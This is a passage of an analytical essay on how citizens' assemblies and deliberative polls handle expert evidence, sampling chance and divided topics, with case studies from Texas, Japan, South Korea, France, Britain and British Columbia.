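Organisers have several other ways to limit the influence of witnesses and of their own choices, but hardly anyone has tested them. A 2018 review that Roberts and colleagues cite found that nearly all panels take evidence in much the same way, which leaves researchers little to compare. Only two of the nine comparison projects had published evaluations.

The most common safeguard is an oversight board with members from rival camps. Like the Danish planning committees, such a board can miss an assumption that all its members share. It can also fail for practical reasons. The Scottish board had an agreed list of candidates, but most of them declined.

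Vetting the testimony in advance proved difficult in Scotland. Witnesses made some unsupported claims, and three of them later said that the organisers should have screened the evidence. Yet none of them had sent in their slides beforehand when the organisers asked. Publishing recordings of the testimony, as the South Australian organisers did, may work better. It lets experts outside the room point out errors, and witnesses have a reason to be careful if they know that colleagues may be watching. However, corrections can help the jury only if they arrive before it votes.

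Disagreement between witnesses may be the most useful protection. Roberts and colleagues quote Fishkin's observation from deliberative polls that participants feel freer to examine an issue for themselves once they learn that the experts disagree. *Citizens' assemblies are open to manipulation* goes further and calls for opposing briefs, as in a court. The Scottish witnesses all thought a debate between two sides was a poor format, mostly because complex questions have more than two. Roberts and colleagues favour a compromise in which jurors question several witnesses together, so that they can ask one to respond to another and find out whether the witnesses disagree about the facts or about what matters.

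Jurors can also learn how to question evidence before they hear any. Oregon's panels begin with an exercise in weighing competing arguments and separating factual disagreements from disagreements about values. The Scottish juries had no such session, and the project's report recommended one. On the juries' second Saturday, two organisers acted as "information officers", who looked up what the handbook or a witness had said and sometimes challenged the jurors when they agreed too easily. The project team thought this deepened the discussion, but it also meant that two organisers could influence the result after the witnesses who might have contradicted them had left.

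## Would a different panel reach the same answer?

If a panel's verdict reflects considered values, a similar panel should usually reach the same verdict. Researchers can test this by putting the same question to different people from the same population, with different witnesses. If the second panel disagrees, a minister who relied on the first alone would have mistaken a chance result for the public's considered view.

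### The luck of the draw

A random panel of 15 may reject an option that 60% of the informed public would favour. If each member decides independently, the chance that exactly *k* of them favour the option is

C(15, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(15 − *k*)

where C(15, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of 15. The option loses if seven or fewer support it, and adding up the chances for *k* = 0 to 7 gives 21%.

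The table repeats the calculation for a panel of 99, a panel the size of South Korea's in 2017, and a public that is almost evenly split.

| Panel size | 60% support: wrong majority | 60% support: two panels disagree | 52% support: wrong majority | 52% support: two panels disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 21% | 34% | 44% | 49% |
| 99 | 2% | 4% | 34% | 45% |
| 471 | almost never | almost never | 19% | 31% |

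Two consensus conferences on the same question could easily disagree even if the organisers of both did everything right. On a close question, a panel of 99 isn't much more reliable, and a narrow vote is weak evidence of which side the public would take if it were informed.

Real panels don't meet the assumptions behind these figures. Quotas usually help a little, because a panel with the right mix of ages and regions varies less from one draw to the next. Self-selection causes bias that a bigger panel doesn't reduce. If the people who accept an invitation lean one way, a panel of 471 will be as biased, on average, as a panel of 15.

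Members also influence each other. If participants sit at tables of 15 and answers from the same table have a correlation of just 0.05, 285 participants provide as much information as about 168 independent people (285 / (1 + 14 × 0.05)). If one persuasive witness sways the whole room, adding members doesn't correct for it, and only a second event with a different witness would reveal it.

### Eight polls in Texas

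Eight electricity companies serving parts of Texas came close to testing whether different panels would reach the same answer between 1996 and 1998. State regulators required them to consider their customers' preferences when planning future supply, but most customers had barely thought about the subject, so each company held a deliberative poll. Luskin, Fishkin and Plane report in *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes* (1999) that an average of 208 people attended each poll, about 8% of those the interviewers had tried to reach. None of the polls had a control group.

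In the best-known result, the share of participants willing to pay extra for wind or solar power rose from 52% to 84%. Lehr, Guild and colleagues (2003), in *Listening to Customers*, report that the median offer was only $1 to $5 a month before the events, depending on the company, and $1.50 to $6.50 afterwards. They also warn that people spend less in practice than they say they will in surveys.

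Support for renewables fell on another measure, which option the company should pursue first. In the first three polls, the share choosing renewables dropped from 67% to 16%, from 71% to 35% and from 67% to 28%. Participants had apparently learned that wind and sun could not yet supply most of their electricity, and that using less electricity was cheap. They still wanted some renewables in the mix and would pay for them, so a reader who saw only one of the two questions would badly misjudge their views.

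Those first three polls come closest to a direct replication. They took place within three months of each other in 1996, for three subsidiaries of one parent company, and used very similar questionnaires. The table shows how average attitudes changed, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Attitude | Central Power and Light, Corpus Christi | West Texas Utilities, Abilene | Southwestern Electric Power, Shreveport |
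|---|---|---|---|
| Build fossil fuel plants | 0.45 to 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.51 | 0.44 to 0.50 |
| Import power | 0.30 to 0.37 | 0.30 to 0.55 | 0.30 to 0.44 |
| Reduce need through efficiency | 0.63 to 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.74 | 0.66 to 0.81 |
| Use renewables | 0.72 to 0.67 | 0.76 to 0.73 | 0.73 to 0.66 |
| Competition is good | 0.61 to 0.56 | 0.60 to 0.52 | 0.58 to 0.38 |

The three groups began with almost the same attitudes, and all five attitudes moved in the same direction in each group. Luskin and colleagues found no item on which opinion moved significantly up in one poll and significantly down in another. Of the 231 experts who appeared across the eight polls, 141 appeared only once and none appeared at all eight. This is fairly strong evidence against the worry that a charismatic speaker decides the result.

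The size of the changes was much less stable. Support for importing power rose more than three times as much in Abilene as in Corpus Christi. Efficiency was the clear first choice in Corpus Christi (46%) and Shreveport (50%), but in Abilene renewables finished slightly ahead of it (35% to 31%). With more than 200 people in each poll, chance differences in who took part are unlikely to explain why renewables did so much better in Abilene than in Corpus Christi. Lehr and colleagues note that the Abilene company's area already had some renewable projects and good prospects for more, so its customers may have had more to gain. But the events also differed in their speakers and length, so these causes can't be separated. A company deciding whether to put more effort into efficiency or wind would have got different advice from different panels.

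Several panels can reach the same result and that result can still depend on what the organisers left out. Support for competition between electricity companies fell in each of the first three polls, where the briefings and discussions hardly covered the subject. By the time of the other five polls, deregulation was a live political issue in Texas, and the organisers put it on the agenda. Support then rose in some polls and fell in others, mostly by amounts that could be due to chance.

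The eight polls also shared a basic design and many of the same organisers, so comparing their results cannot reveal a slant that those organisers brought to every poll. *Listening to Customers* describes the method as "stable and replicable", but two of its authors had helped to run the polls, so that assessment is not independent.

Self-selection seems to have been a smaller problem than the low turnout suggests. Luskin and colleagues compared the people who came with those who gave an interview but stayed at home, and found significant differences on only 6% of the policy questions, roughly what chance would produce. The comparison did not include the majority who refused even the interview.

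### Japan and South Korea

Two Asian governments later used deliberative polls to help decide the future of nuclear power, and the answers look contradictory.

Japan's poll took place in Tokyo on 4 and 5 August 2012, 17 months after the Fukushima accident. The government offered three scenarios for 2030, in which nuclear plants would supply 0%, 15%, or 20–25% of the country's electricity. Interviewers telephoned 6,849 people and 285 attended. Participants spent six hours in small groups and in question sessions with experts, according to Eco-Business' *Deliberative opinion poll conducted on future energy choices*.

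Support for the zero option grew from about a third of participants to 47%, while support for the highest option stayed at 13%, according to *Support for nuke-free Japan rises to 47% after voter discussions*. The middle option ended at 16%. Mikami (2015) explains in *Public Participation in Decision-Making on Energy Policy* that participants rated each scenario from 0 to 10 and counted as supporters only if they gave 6 or more to exactly one scenario. Participants who rated two scenarios that highly counted for neither, so a forced choice might or might not have given the zero option a majority.

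In 2017, South Korea's panel considered two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, on which the government had suspended work. The organising committee interviewed 20,006 people by telephone and invited 500, of whom 471 stayed to the end. The panel had about a month, from an orientation day on 16 September to a three-day meeting in mid-October. According to Participedia, each side wrote its own chapter of a 70-page sourcebook.

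The final vote was 59.5% to 40.5% for finishing the reactors. If the informed public had been evenly split, a random panel of 471 would produce a gap that wide less than once in 10,000 draws, so chance in selecting the panel is not a plausible explanation. The committee's chair said that members became increasingly convinced as the process went on, especially those in their twenties and thirties (Jung, 2017, *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*). But supporters of the reactors already outnumbered opponents in the first survey, when more than a third of members were undecided. Much of the growth on both sides must therefore have come from undecided people making up their minds, rather than from people changing their views.

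Although 59.5% of the Korean panel wanted to finish the two reactors, a majority also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power, so it would be wrong to conclude that one panel rejected nuclear power and the other embraced it. When the Koreans were asked about nuclear power in general, 53.2% wanted less of it, 35.5% wanted no change and only 9.7% wanted more, according to Power Magazine. Since 59.5% and 53.2% add up to more than 100%, at least one member in eight must have wanted both to finish the reactors and to cut back on nuclear power overall.

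A person could reasonably want to finish these two reactors and build no more. They were about 30% complete and had reportedly cost 1.4 billion dollars. The money already spent is no reason to continue, but finishing a partly built reactor costs less than building a new one. The Japanese participants were choosing a direction for 2030, and none of their scenarios involved a half-built plant. Much of the contradiction therefore comes from the two groups being asked different questions.

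Circumstances also differed. The Fukushima accident had happened in Japan, and huge crowds were demonstrating outside the prime minister's office that summer (at least 150,000 people on one June evening according to the organisers, 17,000 according to the police). Participants also seem to have distrusted everyone who might have guided them. *Nuclear energy policy and national deliberative poll*, a summary of research on the event, describes a public that could find no reliable authority, even among nuclear specialists. A stable power supply was a main reason for the Korean vote, according to VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*.

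The two polls also differed in quality, which further complicates the comparison. Matsui (2020), in *Nuclear Policy Decision Making and Deliberative Democracy*, judges the Japanese participants to have been far less representative than the Korean ones, and adds that interested parties had no role in Japan. PA Times' *Energy Solutions* calls the Japanese sample generally accurate, but only about 4% of the people interviewed attended, which leaves much room for self-selection. White (2015), in *Japan's 2012 National Debate on Energy and Environment Policy*, also notes that the government published its programme for the debate on 29 June and began three days later. Mikami and other researchers warned that same day that this left too little time to prepare a fair event.

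Circumstances and framing can probably explain the different answers without chance. However, country, question, briefing, length and recruitment all changed at once, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each contributed. The comparison also isn't evidence that deliberation is unreliable, because the panels answered different questions and so didn't contradict each other.

Researchers and a non-governmental organisation ran a second Japanese poll in the same month, in the city of Kawasaki, near Tokyo, but it was too small to be much of a check on the national one. They wrote to 3,000 residents chosen at random, of whom 670 replied and 57 took part. With so few people, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, so only a very large difference between the two polls could have been distinguished from chance.

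### One question in many countries

Organisers can also put the same question to panels in different countries. The Danish Board of Technology coordinated one such exercise, World Wide Views on Global Warming, in September 2009. Panels in 38 countries, usually of about 100 people, discussed the same questions on the same day with the same background material. Large majorities wanted a strong agreement at the Copenhagen climate summit that December.

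Such wide agreement makes it unlikely that the result depended on one country's politics or one charismatic moderator. But every panel had the same briefing, so an omission in it would have affected all of them. The votes also show only the panels' final views, not how much the day changed them, and many participants may have arrived wanting a strong agreement.

Organisers in Denmark, France, Canada, Australia and elsewhere held separate consensus conferences on genetically modified food, each with its own experts and briefings. The political theorists John Dryzek and Robert Goodin, with Aviezer Tucker and Bernard Reber, compared lay panels on the subject in *Promethean elites encounter precautionary publics* (2009) and found that the panels were almost always more cautious than the officials and politicians who governed them. The Danish panel of 1999, which called for very strict regulation,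 fits this pattern.

Because the briefings differed, this agreement is stronger evidence than the agreement in World Wide Views, but it has two other possible explanations. First, the Danish reports suggest that consensus conferences tend to approve any technology with conditions, and conditional approval will look cautious next to an enthusiastic ministry. Second, the panels were compared with elites rather than the wider public. If people who never attended a conference were just as wary of modified food, the panels may only have repeated what the public already thought.

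Dryzek and Tucker had earlier compared consensus conferences in Denmark, France and the United States, focusing mainly on how each political system used them. They found that similar events had quite different political roles. That matters to anyone who hopes to influence policy, but it is not evidence about whether the panels reached similar conclusions.

### How little has been repeated

A strict replication would draw two panels from the same population, ask them the same question and give them different organisers, briefings and witnesses. None of the cases above does all of this. The first three Texas polls come closest, though they drew on neighbouring populations and shared organisers. The three Scottish wind farm juries met in towns with different experience of wind power. An American forum on human enhancement ran at six sites, but all six were part of a single project.

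Cost is one reason for the gap, and another is that sponsors want an answer about their own constituents. Lehr and colleagues think fewer than eight polls might have produced the same basic results in Texas, but no company believed that another company's customers could represent its own.

A government that can afford 200 participants could learn a good deal about whether a different panel would reach the same answer by splitting them into two panels of 100, with separate moderators and witnesses. It would need to compare more than the majority decisions, because two panels that decided by tossing a coin would agree half the time. Similar percentages on several questions, for similar reasons, would be much less likely to occur by chance.

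## How did climate assemblies handle a problem with many technical parts?

Climate assemblies often split their members into groups and give each group a different part of the question. Cutting a country's emissions involves cars, boilers, farms, factories and power stations, and nobody can study all of these in a few weekends. But a member may then know one part well and have to take the rest of a national plan on trust.

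Researchers followed two of these assemblies closely. *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) draws on the notes and surveys of about thirty social scientists who sat in on the French Citizens' Convention for Climate. *Evaluation of Climate Assembly UK* (Elstub, Farrell and colleagues, 2021) was done at the request of Parliament, which had also commissioned the assembly.

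| | French Citizens' Convention for Climate | Climate Assembly UK |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 150 planned, 159 took part | 108 |
| Task | Cut emissions by at least 40% by 2030 from 1990 levels, "in a spirit of social justice" | Say how the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050 |
| Meetings | Seven sessions, October 2019 to June 2020 | Six weekends, January to May 2020 |
| Cost | €6.7 million | About £560,000 |
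| Topic groups | Five | Three |
| Who devised the measures | Mostly members, with expert and legal help | Mostly experts, who presented options |
| Who voted on a group's measures | The whole convention | For many measures, only that group |

Net zero means that a country removes as much greenhouse gas from the atmosphere as it still emits.

### Five groups and one French plan

France's climate convention grew out of the Yellow Vest protests, which began in November 2018, partly over a planned rise in the carbon tax that the protesters thought unfair to the poor. President Macron responded with a national debate and then, in April 2019, announced the convention, a citizens' assembly on climate. He promised to pass its proposals "without filter" to the government, parliament or a referendum, and in return he wanted texts that were ready to become law.

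A governance committee divided the work into housing, transport, food, consumption, and production and labour, and assigned members to these groups at random. All five concern how people use energy, so the convention hardly discussed how France should produce it or what should happen to the country's nuclear plants.

From the second session to the sixth, each group heard experts, argued and drafted. Between sessions, the facilitators compiled the drafts, 19 technical advisers assessed them, and six lawyers put them into legal language. The members then reworked the result. In the sixth session, the groups presented their work to each other. All members then voted on any amendment that at least 20 of them supported.

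Giraudet and colleagues conclude that members chose the ideas and advisers turned them into detailed proposals. The measures on buildings and European farm policy strongly reflected experts' views. Those on motorway speeds and the food industry differed noticeably from what most experts had suggested, so members did not simply adopt what the advisers gave them. But the observers also saw experts push certain measures and dismiss others, and the facilitators did not always step in. Invited speakers usually presented their views in turn, with no chance to challenge each other's evidence, so members lacked one of the better protections against a misleading witness.

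### The tax that the convention stopped discussing

Many economists regard a carbon tax as the cheapest way to cut emissions, and the members were fairly open to it at first. In the first session, 72 of the 136 who answered a survey supported raising it. In the second, many still supported it if the revenue paid for climate measures.

That same weekend, economists came to a plenary session to discuss the arguments for and against the tax. A few members angrily interrupted, saying they were not there to make up for the government's failings. One of them cited a question in the researchers' survey as proof of a hidden agenda. The researchers later conceded that a few of their questions could look biased, and reworded them. The convention never returned to the subject. In June 2020, 57% of the 105 members who voted favoured a five-year moratorium before any discussion of an increase, and 28%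 were against.

Giraudet and colleagues count this as a sign of independence, since the governance committee had planned a special group on the carbon tax and the members got rid of it. The decision was certainly independent of the organisers, but it is less clear that it was independent of the few who shouted. Members may have had good reasons to reject the tax, most obviously because the last attempt had hurt poor households and caused months of unrest. However, they did not discuss the tax after the second session, and further discussion could have covered versions that returned the money to those households. The final vote is therefore poor evidence of what members would have thought of a carbon tax after studying it.

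### Voting on 149 measures

The members voted on 150 measures in 44 blocks, and learned the voting rules only a few hours beforehand. They rejected one block, a proposal to cut the working week from 35 to 28 hours, which many called unrealistic. A lower speed limit on motorways passed with 60% of the vote. The other 42 blocks each received between 85% and 100%.

These figures are less impressive given that each member had helped to draw up only about a fifth of the measures. Voting by block also made it hard to reject one measure without losing the others in the same block. Members also trusted each other, and 63 of them rated their confidence in the other groups' work at an average of 7.8 out of 10.

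Members had reason to trust the other groups. The organisers had formed the groups by lottery, so members could expect each group to hold much the same range of values as their own. However, the only two proposals that met real resistance concerned working hours and driving speeds, which anyone can judge from daily life. Measures such as putting carbon accounts into company balance sheets passed easily. These may simply have been better ideas, but members may also have deferred to the other groups where they had no experience themselves.

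Members approved the package without knowing whether it would meet the target of cutting emissions by 40%. A few days before the vote, the technical advisers rated the measures' effects on a scale from low to high, but they did not estimate the combined effect. Giraudet and colleagues say that the convention probably lacked the resources to do so. Eight months later, the government introduced a bill that reworked the proposals, and estimated that the bill would achieve between half and two-thirds of the target. France's High Council on Climate, an advisory body, thought the true figure was lower. These estimates do not show that the original 149 measures would have fallen short, because the bill had changed them.

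### Prepared options in Britain

Six House of Commons committees set the British assembly's question, listed its topics and said which to drop if time ran short. The low-priority topics included freight, industry's direct emissions and the emissions from making imported goods.

All the members spent the first weekend on climate science and ethics, and agreed on 25 principles. The organisers then divided them at random, within quotas, into three groups of about 36. One group considered travel, another the home, and the third shopping, food, farming and land use. Nobody could change groups. After the pandemic closed the venue, the whole assembly reunited online to consider electricity and ways of removing greenhouse gases from the air.

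Four "expert leads" wrote scenarios and policy options with the members' earlier discussions in mind, and the members debated and voted on them. The travel group, for example, rejected a 65% rise in air passenger numbers between 2018 and 2050 but accepted a rise of 25% to 50%, depending on how fast technology improved. According to Climate Assembly UK's *The path to net zero*, 80% agreed that taxes should rise as people fly more often and further.

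When experts prepare the options, they can work out beforehand how each one would affect emissions. The French members never learned this about their package. But the experts also decide which options exist. Some members who were given prepared options resented this, and one refused to take part in the first vote because "I didn't own what was being asked of me".

### What did members learn?

At the end, 59% of the British members who answered both surveys said they knew more about climate change than at the start. Elstub and colleagues also set four true-or-false questions, and the share of correct answers rose. The questions covered whether fossil fuels are the main cause of rising carbon dioxide, whether climate change will raise crop yields overall, whether it makes heavy downpours rarer, and whether the planet will keep warming until emissions reach net zero.

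Like the Manchester quiz of 1994, this one did not cover the choices members had to make. All four answers came from the first weekend, before the assembly split into groups. The quiz therefore cannot show whether the travel group understood travel policy, let alone whether its members understood what the other groups had decided.

Members also became more optimistic about the 2050 target. Their average rating of its difficulty fell from 5.45 to 4.17 on a scale from 1 (easily achievable) to 7 (difficult), and they credited the expert panels for the change slightly more than each other. They may have learned that the necessary technology existed, or they may equally have been influenced by the confidence of speakers whose job was to explain how to reach net zero.

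There is even less evidence from France. Giraudet and colleagues surveyed members' values and opinions but report no test of knowledge, and too few members returned the questionnaires in the middle sessions. In the last session, 92% of the 65 members who answered named outside experts among the main sources of their opinions, but this doesn't show how well they understood the experts.

Several British members said they had missed things. One objected to reports that the assembly supported a decision when he had "not had any information about what to do in the home". The organisers had arranged short presentations on the other groups' topics, and members could watch recordings, but he said he had heard the conclusions and not the information that led to them.

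### What falls between the groups

Suppose a country's homes, transport and food each emit 100 units, and it has to cut 120 of the 300. If three groups each cut their own sector by 40%, the country meets its target. But people who had studied all three sectors might prefer to cut 60 from homes, 50 from transport and only 10 from food, because they mind changes to their diet most. A group that covers only one sector can't make that choice. And if each group cuts less from its own sector because it expects the others to cut more, the country misses the target even though every group made a defensible decision.

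A similar problem arose in Britain over flying. The travel group chose a future in which aviation would still emit 30 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2050, which somebody would have to remove from the atmosphere. Two months later the whole assembly voted on how to remove it. AOL's *Recommendations from UK’s first national citizens assembly on climate change* (2020) reports that members favoured forests, peatlands, soil and timber buildings, and were less keen on removal technologies. Whether trees and peat could absorb that much depends on their capacity and on how much farms and other sources still emit. The travel group settled on a level of flying before it had heard the detailed evidence about these quantities.

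The assembly's own report calls its recommendations "internally consistent and coherent". Much of that coherence may have come from the expert leads, who wrote the options for all three groups and could have made sure that they fitted together. Members would have found it hard to ensure coherence themselves, because officials counted many ballots after the weekend and members sometimes went on to the next decision without knowing the result of the last.

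In the French assembly, everyone voted on every measure, including measures that most of them had not studied, while in the British assembly only the members who had heard the evidence voted on many of the measures. A British organiser defended this restriction by asking what votes from people without that information would add if the aim was an informed result.

Elstub, Carrick and colleagues (2021), in *The Scope of Climate Assemblies*, found that the small number of people voting weakened the recommendations in Whitehall. One civil servant said it was hard to impress a minister with something on which 36 or 37 people had voted, and another mentioned a measure that 17 people out of 30 had supported. Officials had good reason to discount a vote that close, because if the public were evenly divided, a random group of 30 would produce at least 17 votes in favour about three times in ten. They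 had much less reason to discount lopsided votes. The tax on frequent flyers had the support of roughly 28 people out of 35, a result that an evenly divided public would almost never produce by chance.

Organisers could hold both votes and publish them side by side. If the topic group and the rest of the assembly agreed, the measure would have both informed and wide support. If they disagreed, the detailed evidence, or the group's discussion of it, would probably have made a difference.

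Elstub and colleagues also blame the topic groups for a fall in members' sense of influence. When asked whether they had influenced the decisions, 77% of members chose one of the top two answers after the first weekend, but only 29% did after the third, which they spent in topic groups. The two figures are hard to compare because the answer labels seem to have changed from degrees of agreement to degrees of influence. The figure was still only 33% when everyone met together again online, so the prepared options, which members faced in both settings, may explain the fall better than the division into groups.

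Elstub and colleagues propose letting members narrow the question. Parliament would set a broad subject, and after a weekend of basic information the members would decide which parts to study. They could then study those parts together and in greater depth. British Columbia's assembly spent six weekends just learning about electoral systems, a far smaller subject than climate change. But a narrower agenda would leave out some sources of emissions. An assembly that chose homes and cars could give good advice on both, but not on whether to ask more of drivers or of farmers.

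### Where members departed from governments

The whole British assembly heard four experts on electricity and then voted on it. Argus Media's *UK climate assembly backs wind, rejects CCS* gives the support for each source: 95% for offshore wind, 81% for solar power, 78% for onshore wind, 40% for bioenergy, 34% for nuclear power and 22% for fossil fuels with carbon capture. Two months after the assembly reported, the government included nuclear power and carbon capture in its ten-point climate plan.

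The members had reasons for their view of nuclear power. World Nuclear News' *UK Citizens' Assembly demands action on climate change* lists cost among the main disadvantages they saw. But they rated each source separately and did not have to put together a mix that would meet demand on a windless winter evening. Electric cars, which the travel group wanted, and heat pumps, which 80% of the home group approved of, would add to that demand. The result shows which sources members liked, but it is not a considered plan for the power system.

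*Citizens call for sufficiency and regulation* (Lage, Thema and colleagues, 2023) searched the recommendations of eleven climate assemblies, ten national and one for the European Union, for "sufficiency" policies. These policies reduce how much people consume and produce, for example by banning some advertising, whereas efficiency policies supply the same goods with less energy. Of 860 recommendations on cutting emissions, 332 (39%) involved sufficiency. That share was three to six times as high as in the official energy and climate plans of EU governments. Assembly members' average approval rate for the sufficiency policies was 93%.

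Lage and colleagues infer that governments avoid such policies for reasons other than a lack of public legitimacy. The gap is large and appears across many countries, so it probably reflects a real difference between what assemblies and ministries are willing to propose. It is harder to say which of them judges better. Assembly members don't face lobbyists or elections, which may free them to say what the problem requires, but they also don't have to answer for the results.

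The figures have limits too. Lage and colleagues counted proposals rather than the emissions each would save, so a ban on some advertisements counts as much as renovating every house in the country. The 93% comes from votes on proposals that mostly passed, in some cases in block votes or after a search for consensus. Framing probably matters as well. The French organisers based all five groups on energy use, and people asked to discuss demand will naturally propose reducing it. In Britain, where the options included cleaner technology, the travel group preferred electric cars and better public transport, and wanted to reduce car use by only 2% to 5% a decade.

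Later assemblies mostly changed the task rather than finding a way for every member to consider the whole problem. Finland's panel of 33 reviewed a list of measures drawn up by the environment ministry. This lets a small group look across many sectors, but the ministry decides what is on the list. Austria's 84 members worked towards climate neutrality by 2040 and needed consensus or near-consensus. The Global Assembly of 2021 met online, with 100 people from around the world, and produced a declaration made up largely of broad principles. Members can all understand and endorse principles without dividing into groups, but principles leave difficult trade-offs for others to decide. None of these cases compared divided and undivided assemblies on the same question, so they can't show how much is lost by dividing members into groups.

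### What governments did with the proposals

Macron accepted 146 of the 149 French proposals and vetoed three: a new preamble to the constitution, a 4% tax on dividends and a lower motorway speed limit. His government then rewrote many of the others, and parliament passed a law in July 2021. At an extra session in February 2021, members had already given the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10. About 20 of them seem to have given zero on principle, regardless of how far the advisers said the government had followed a given measure.

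The members had been promised "no filter" and had reason to feel cheated, although Oeko-Institut's *EU citizen assemblies call for more sufficiency in climate action plans* notes that France did ban some short domestic flights. As with South Korea's reactors, the government's response is not evidence of how good the panel's judgment was. The Ecologic Institute (2021) concludes from the British case that even good recommendations have little chance without political backing.

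Public opinion is a somewhat better check, though it measures agreement rather than understanding. In two surveys of the French population, more than 65% supported each of the measures the convention had considered for a referendum. Yet in the second survey, only 28% trusted randomly chosen citizens to deliberate productively on complex issues. The convention's members could have asked for a referendum on their technical measures, but between 60% and 80% of them voted against it, partly because some thought the public would be less "enlightened" than they had become. Others feared that people would use the vote to pass judgment on Macron, or dreaded having to campaign.

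## How did constitutional assemblies decide questions of principle and of institutional design?

Most members of France's climate convention did not want the public to vote on their technical measures. Proposals from several constitutional assemblies did go to a public vote, because the government had promised one or the constitution required it. These assemblies considered questions of institutional design, such as the choice of electoral system, which few people know much about or have strong feelings about. They also considered questions of principle, such as abortion, on which most adults have a view before they hear any evidence.

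### Choosing an electoral system

In 2004 British Columbia used first past the post to elect its legislature, a system in which the candidate with the most votes in each district wins its seat. The Liberals had won the most votes in 1996 and still lost the election. In 2001 they won 77 of the 79 seats with 58% of the vote, and then kept a promise to let a citizens' assembly review the system.

The British Columbia Citizens' Assembly's *Making Every Vote Count* (2004) describes how staff wrote to 23,034 people, heard back from 1,715 who were interested, and drew one man and one woman by lot from each district. The draw produced no Aboriginal members, so staff added two. The 160 members spent six weekends learning about electoral systems, held 50 public hearings, received 1,603 written submissions, and met for another six weekends to decide.

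By October they were comparing two alternatives. Under the single transferable vote (STV), each district elects several representatives and voters number the candidates in order of preference. To win a seat, a candidate usually needs a quota of just over 1/(*s* + 1) of the votes, where *s* is the number of seats. Votes above the quota pass to the voters' next choices. If nobody reaches the quota, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out and those votes also pass to the voters' next choices. Under the mixed member proportional system (MMP), voters vote for a local representative and for a party. Parties that win too few local seats for their share of the vote receive extra seats from their lists.

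STV requires a compromise between proportional results and local representation. In a district with seven seats, a party needs an eighth of the vote to win one, but in a district with two seats it needs a third. The assembly proposed four to seven seats per district in the more populous south and two or three in the north, where the largest districts already covered more than 160,000 square kilometres. This would make northern results less proportional but keep representatives closer to their voters.

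On 23 October the members preferred STV to MMP by 123 votes to 31. The next day they voted 142 to 11 against keeping first past the post and 146 to 7 to recommend STV. Since STV beat both rivals, the order of the votes did not decide the winner, as it could in the earlier example of coal, gas and wind.

### Did the choice follow from their values?

Before comparing systems, the members met in small groups to choose their three most important values and the least important one. They settled on proportional results, local representation and voter choice. Every group put strong majority government last, which shocked some observers because it is the main argument for first past the post. Lang (2007) observed nearly all the meetings and interviewed about a third of the members. In *But Is It for Real?*, she reports that the lecturers had presented stable government as the old system's greatest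 virtue, but members replied that a stable government can also ignore voters between elections. They said little about courts and opposition parties, which also restrain governments, but they had understood the argument for stability and had a reason for rejecting it.

Rejecting first past the post made sense given those values. The choice of STV over MMP is harder to explain, because the members had agreed that both systems served all three values. Lang's account suggests that they cared most about whom a representative answers to. Under STV, voters can choose between candidates of the same party, so a representative who neglects the district may lose to a colleague. Many members had also come to distrust political parties, and MMP relies on party lists.

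The procedure may also have helped STV. Staff counted about five decisions needed to design an STV system, against 15 or 16 for MMP, and recommended starting with STV because it would be easier. The members finished it in a weekend and were pleased with the result. The following weekend they struggled with MMP and left several parts undecided, so they eventually compared a complete STV design with an incomplete MMP one. Hayward (2013), in *Citizens' Assemblies and Policy Reform in New Zealand*, notes that members' preferences shifted from MMP to STV during the autumn. They may have changed their minds for good reasons, but they might have viewed MMP more favourably if they had designed it first.

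Staff also told the members to keep the legislature at 79 seats, although the written mandate did not say so. Several members later told Lang that this had probably favoured STV. With 32 list seats, for example, MMP would leave 47 local districts, on average about 1.7 times as large as the old ones. But a district made by joining two or three northern ones under STV would be two or three times as large. The limit was a problem for both systems, and a northerner concerned only with distance might well have preferred MMP.

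Group pressure seems to have had a limited effect. Members cast paper ballots in the vote between STV and MMP, and the size of STV's victory surprised them. However, Lang writes that supporters of first past the post spoke up late in the next day's debate and sounded as if they expected an attack. Both of that day's votes had 153 ballots, so at least four of the 11 members who wanted to keep the old system must also have voted to recommend the new one. They may have wanted the public to decide or the assembly to look united.

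### Three assemblies, three answers

Ontario and the Netherlands soon held similar assemblies.

| | British Columbia | Ontario | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 160 | 103 | 143 |
| Dates | 2004 | 2006–07 | 2006 |
| Existing system | First past the post | First past the post | Proportional representation |
| Recommendation | STV | MMP | Keep the system, with changes |
| Outcome | 57.7% support in a 2005 referendum that required 60%; 39% in 2009 | 37% support in a 2007 referendum | The government declined to act in 2008 |

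The main comparison of the three assemblies is *When Citizens Decide* (Fournier, van der Kolk and colleagues, 2011), which draws on repeated surveys of the members. It concluded that the two Canadian assemblies chose differently because their members valued different objectives. It found that members started out knowing almost nothing about electoral systems and learned a great deal, and that a vocal few did not drive the decisions. It also reported that taking part made people better informed and more interested in politics but did not otherwise make them better citizens, as advocates of assemblies had hoped it would.

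Knowing how electoral systems work bears more directly on the decision than knowing the facts tested in the Manchester or British climate quizzes. A member who understands how a quota works can see what happens to small parties in a two-seat district. The British Columbia assembly is therefore probably the best evidence so far that lay people can master a technical subject well enough to apply their own values to it. Blais, Carty and Fournier (2009), in *Do citizens' assemblies make reasoned choices?*, call the assembly a particularly good test because few members had even heard of the system they ended up recommending.

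The evaluators were not independent, though. Kenneth Carty, who co-wrote both studies, had designed and delivered British Columbia's lectures. Jonathan Rose, who co-wrote the 2011 book, was Ontario's academic director. Without accusing either of bad faith, French (2012) argues in his review of the research, *Second Thoughts on the First Citizens Assemblies*, that teachers unintentionally bring their own values to a subject and that nobody studied the academic directors' effect on the members. Carty called his first lecture "Our Adversarial Political System" and contrasted first past the post with more consensual systems. A researcher who sat in on a discussion group that day found its members already sympathetic to a less adversarial politics.

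Fournier and colleagues concede that the experts must have had some influence, though their surveys found no sign of bias. The Ontario and British Columbia assemblies chose different systems after similar courses, which counts against simple indoctrination. But the two assemblies had different teachers as well as different members, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of values from that of teaching. French also doubts that a second assembly in British Columbia, with equally good support, would necessarily have chosen STV again. Nobody has held one, so the 146 votes show only how far these members agreed.

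### A moral question in Ireland

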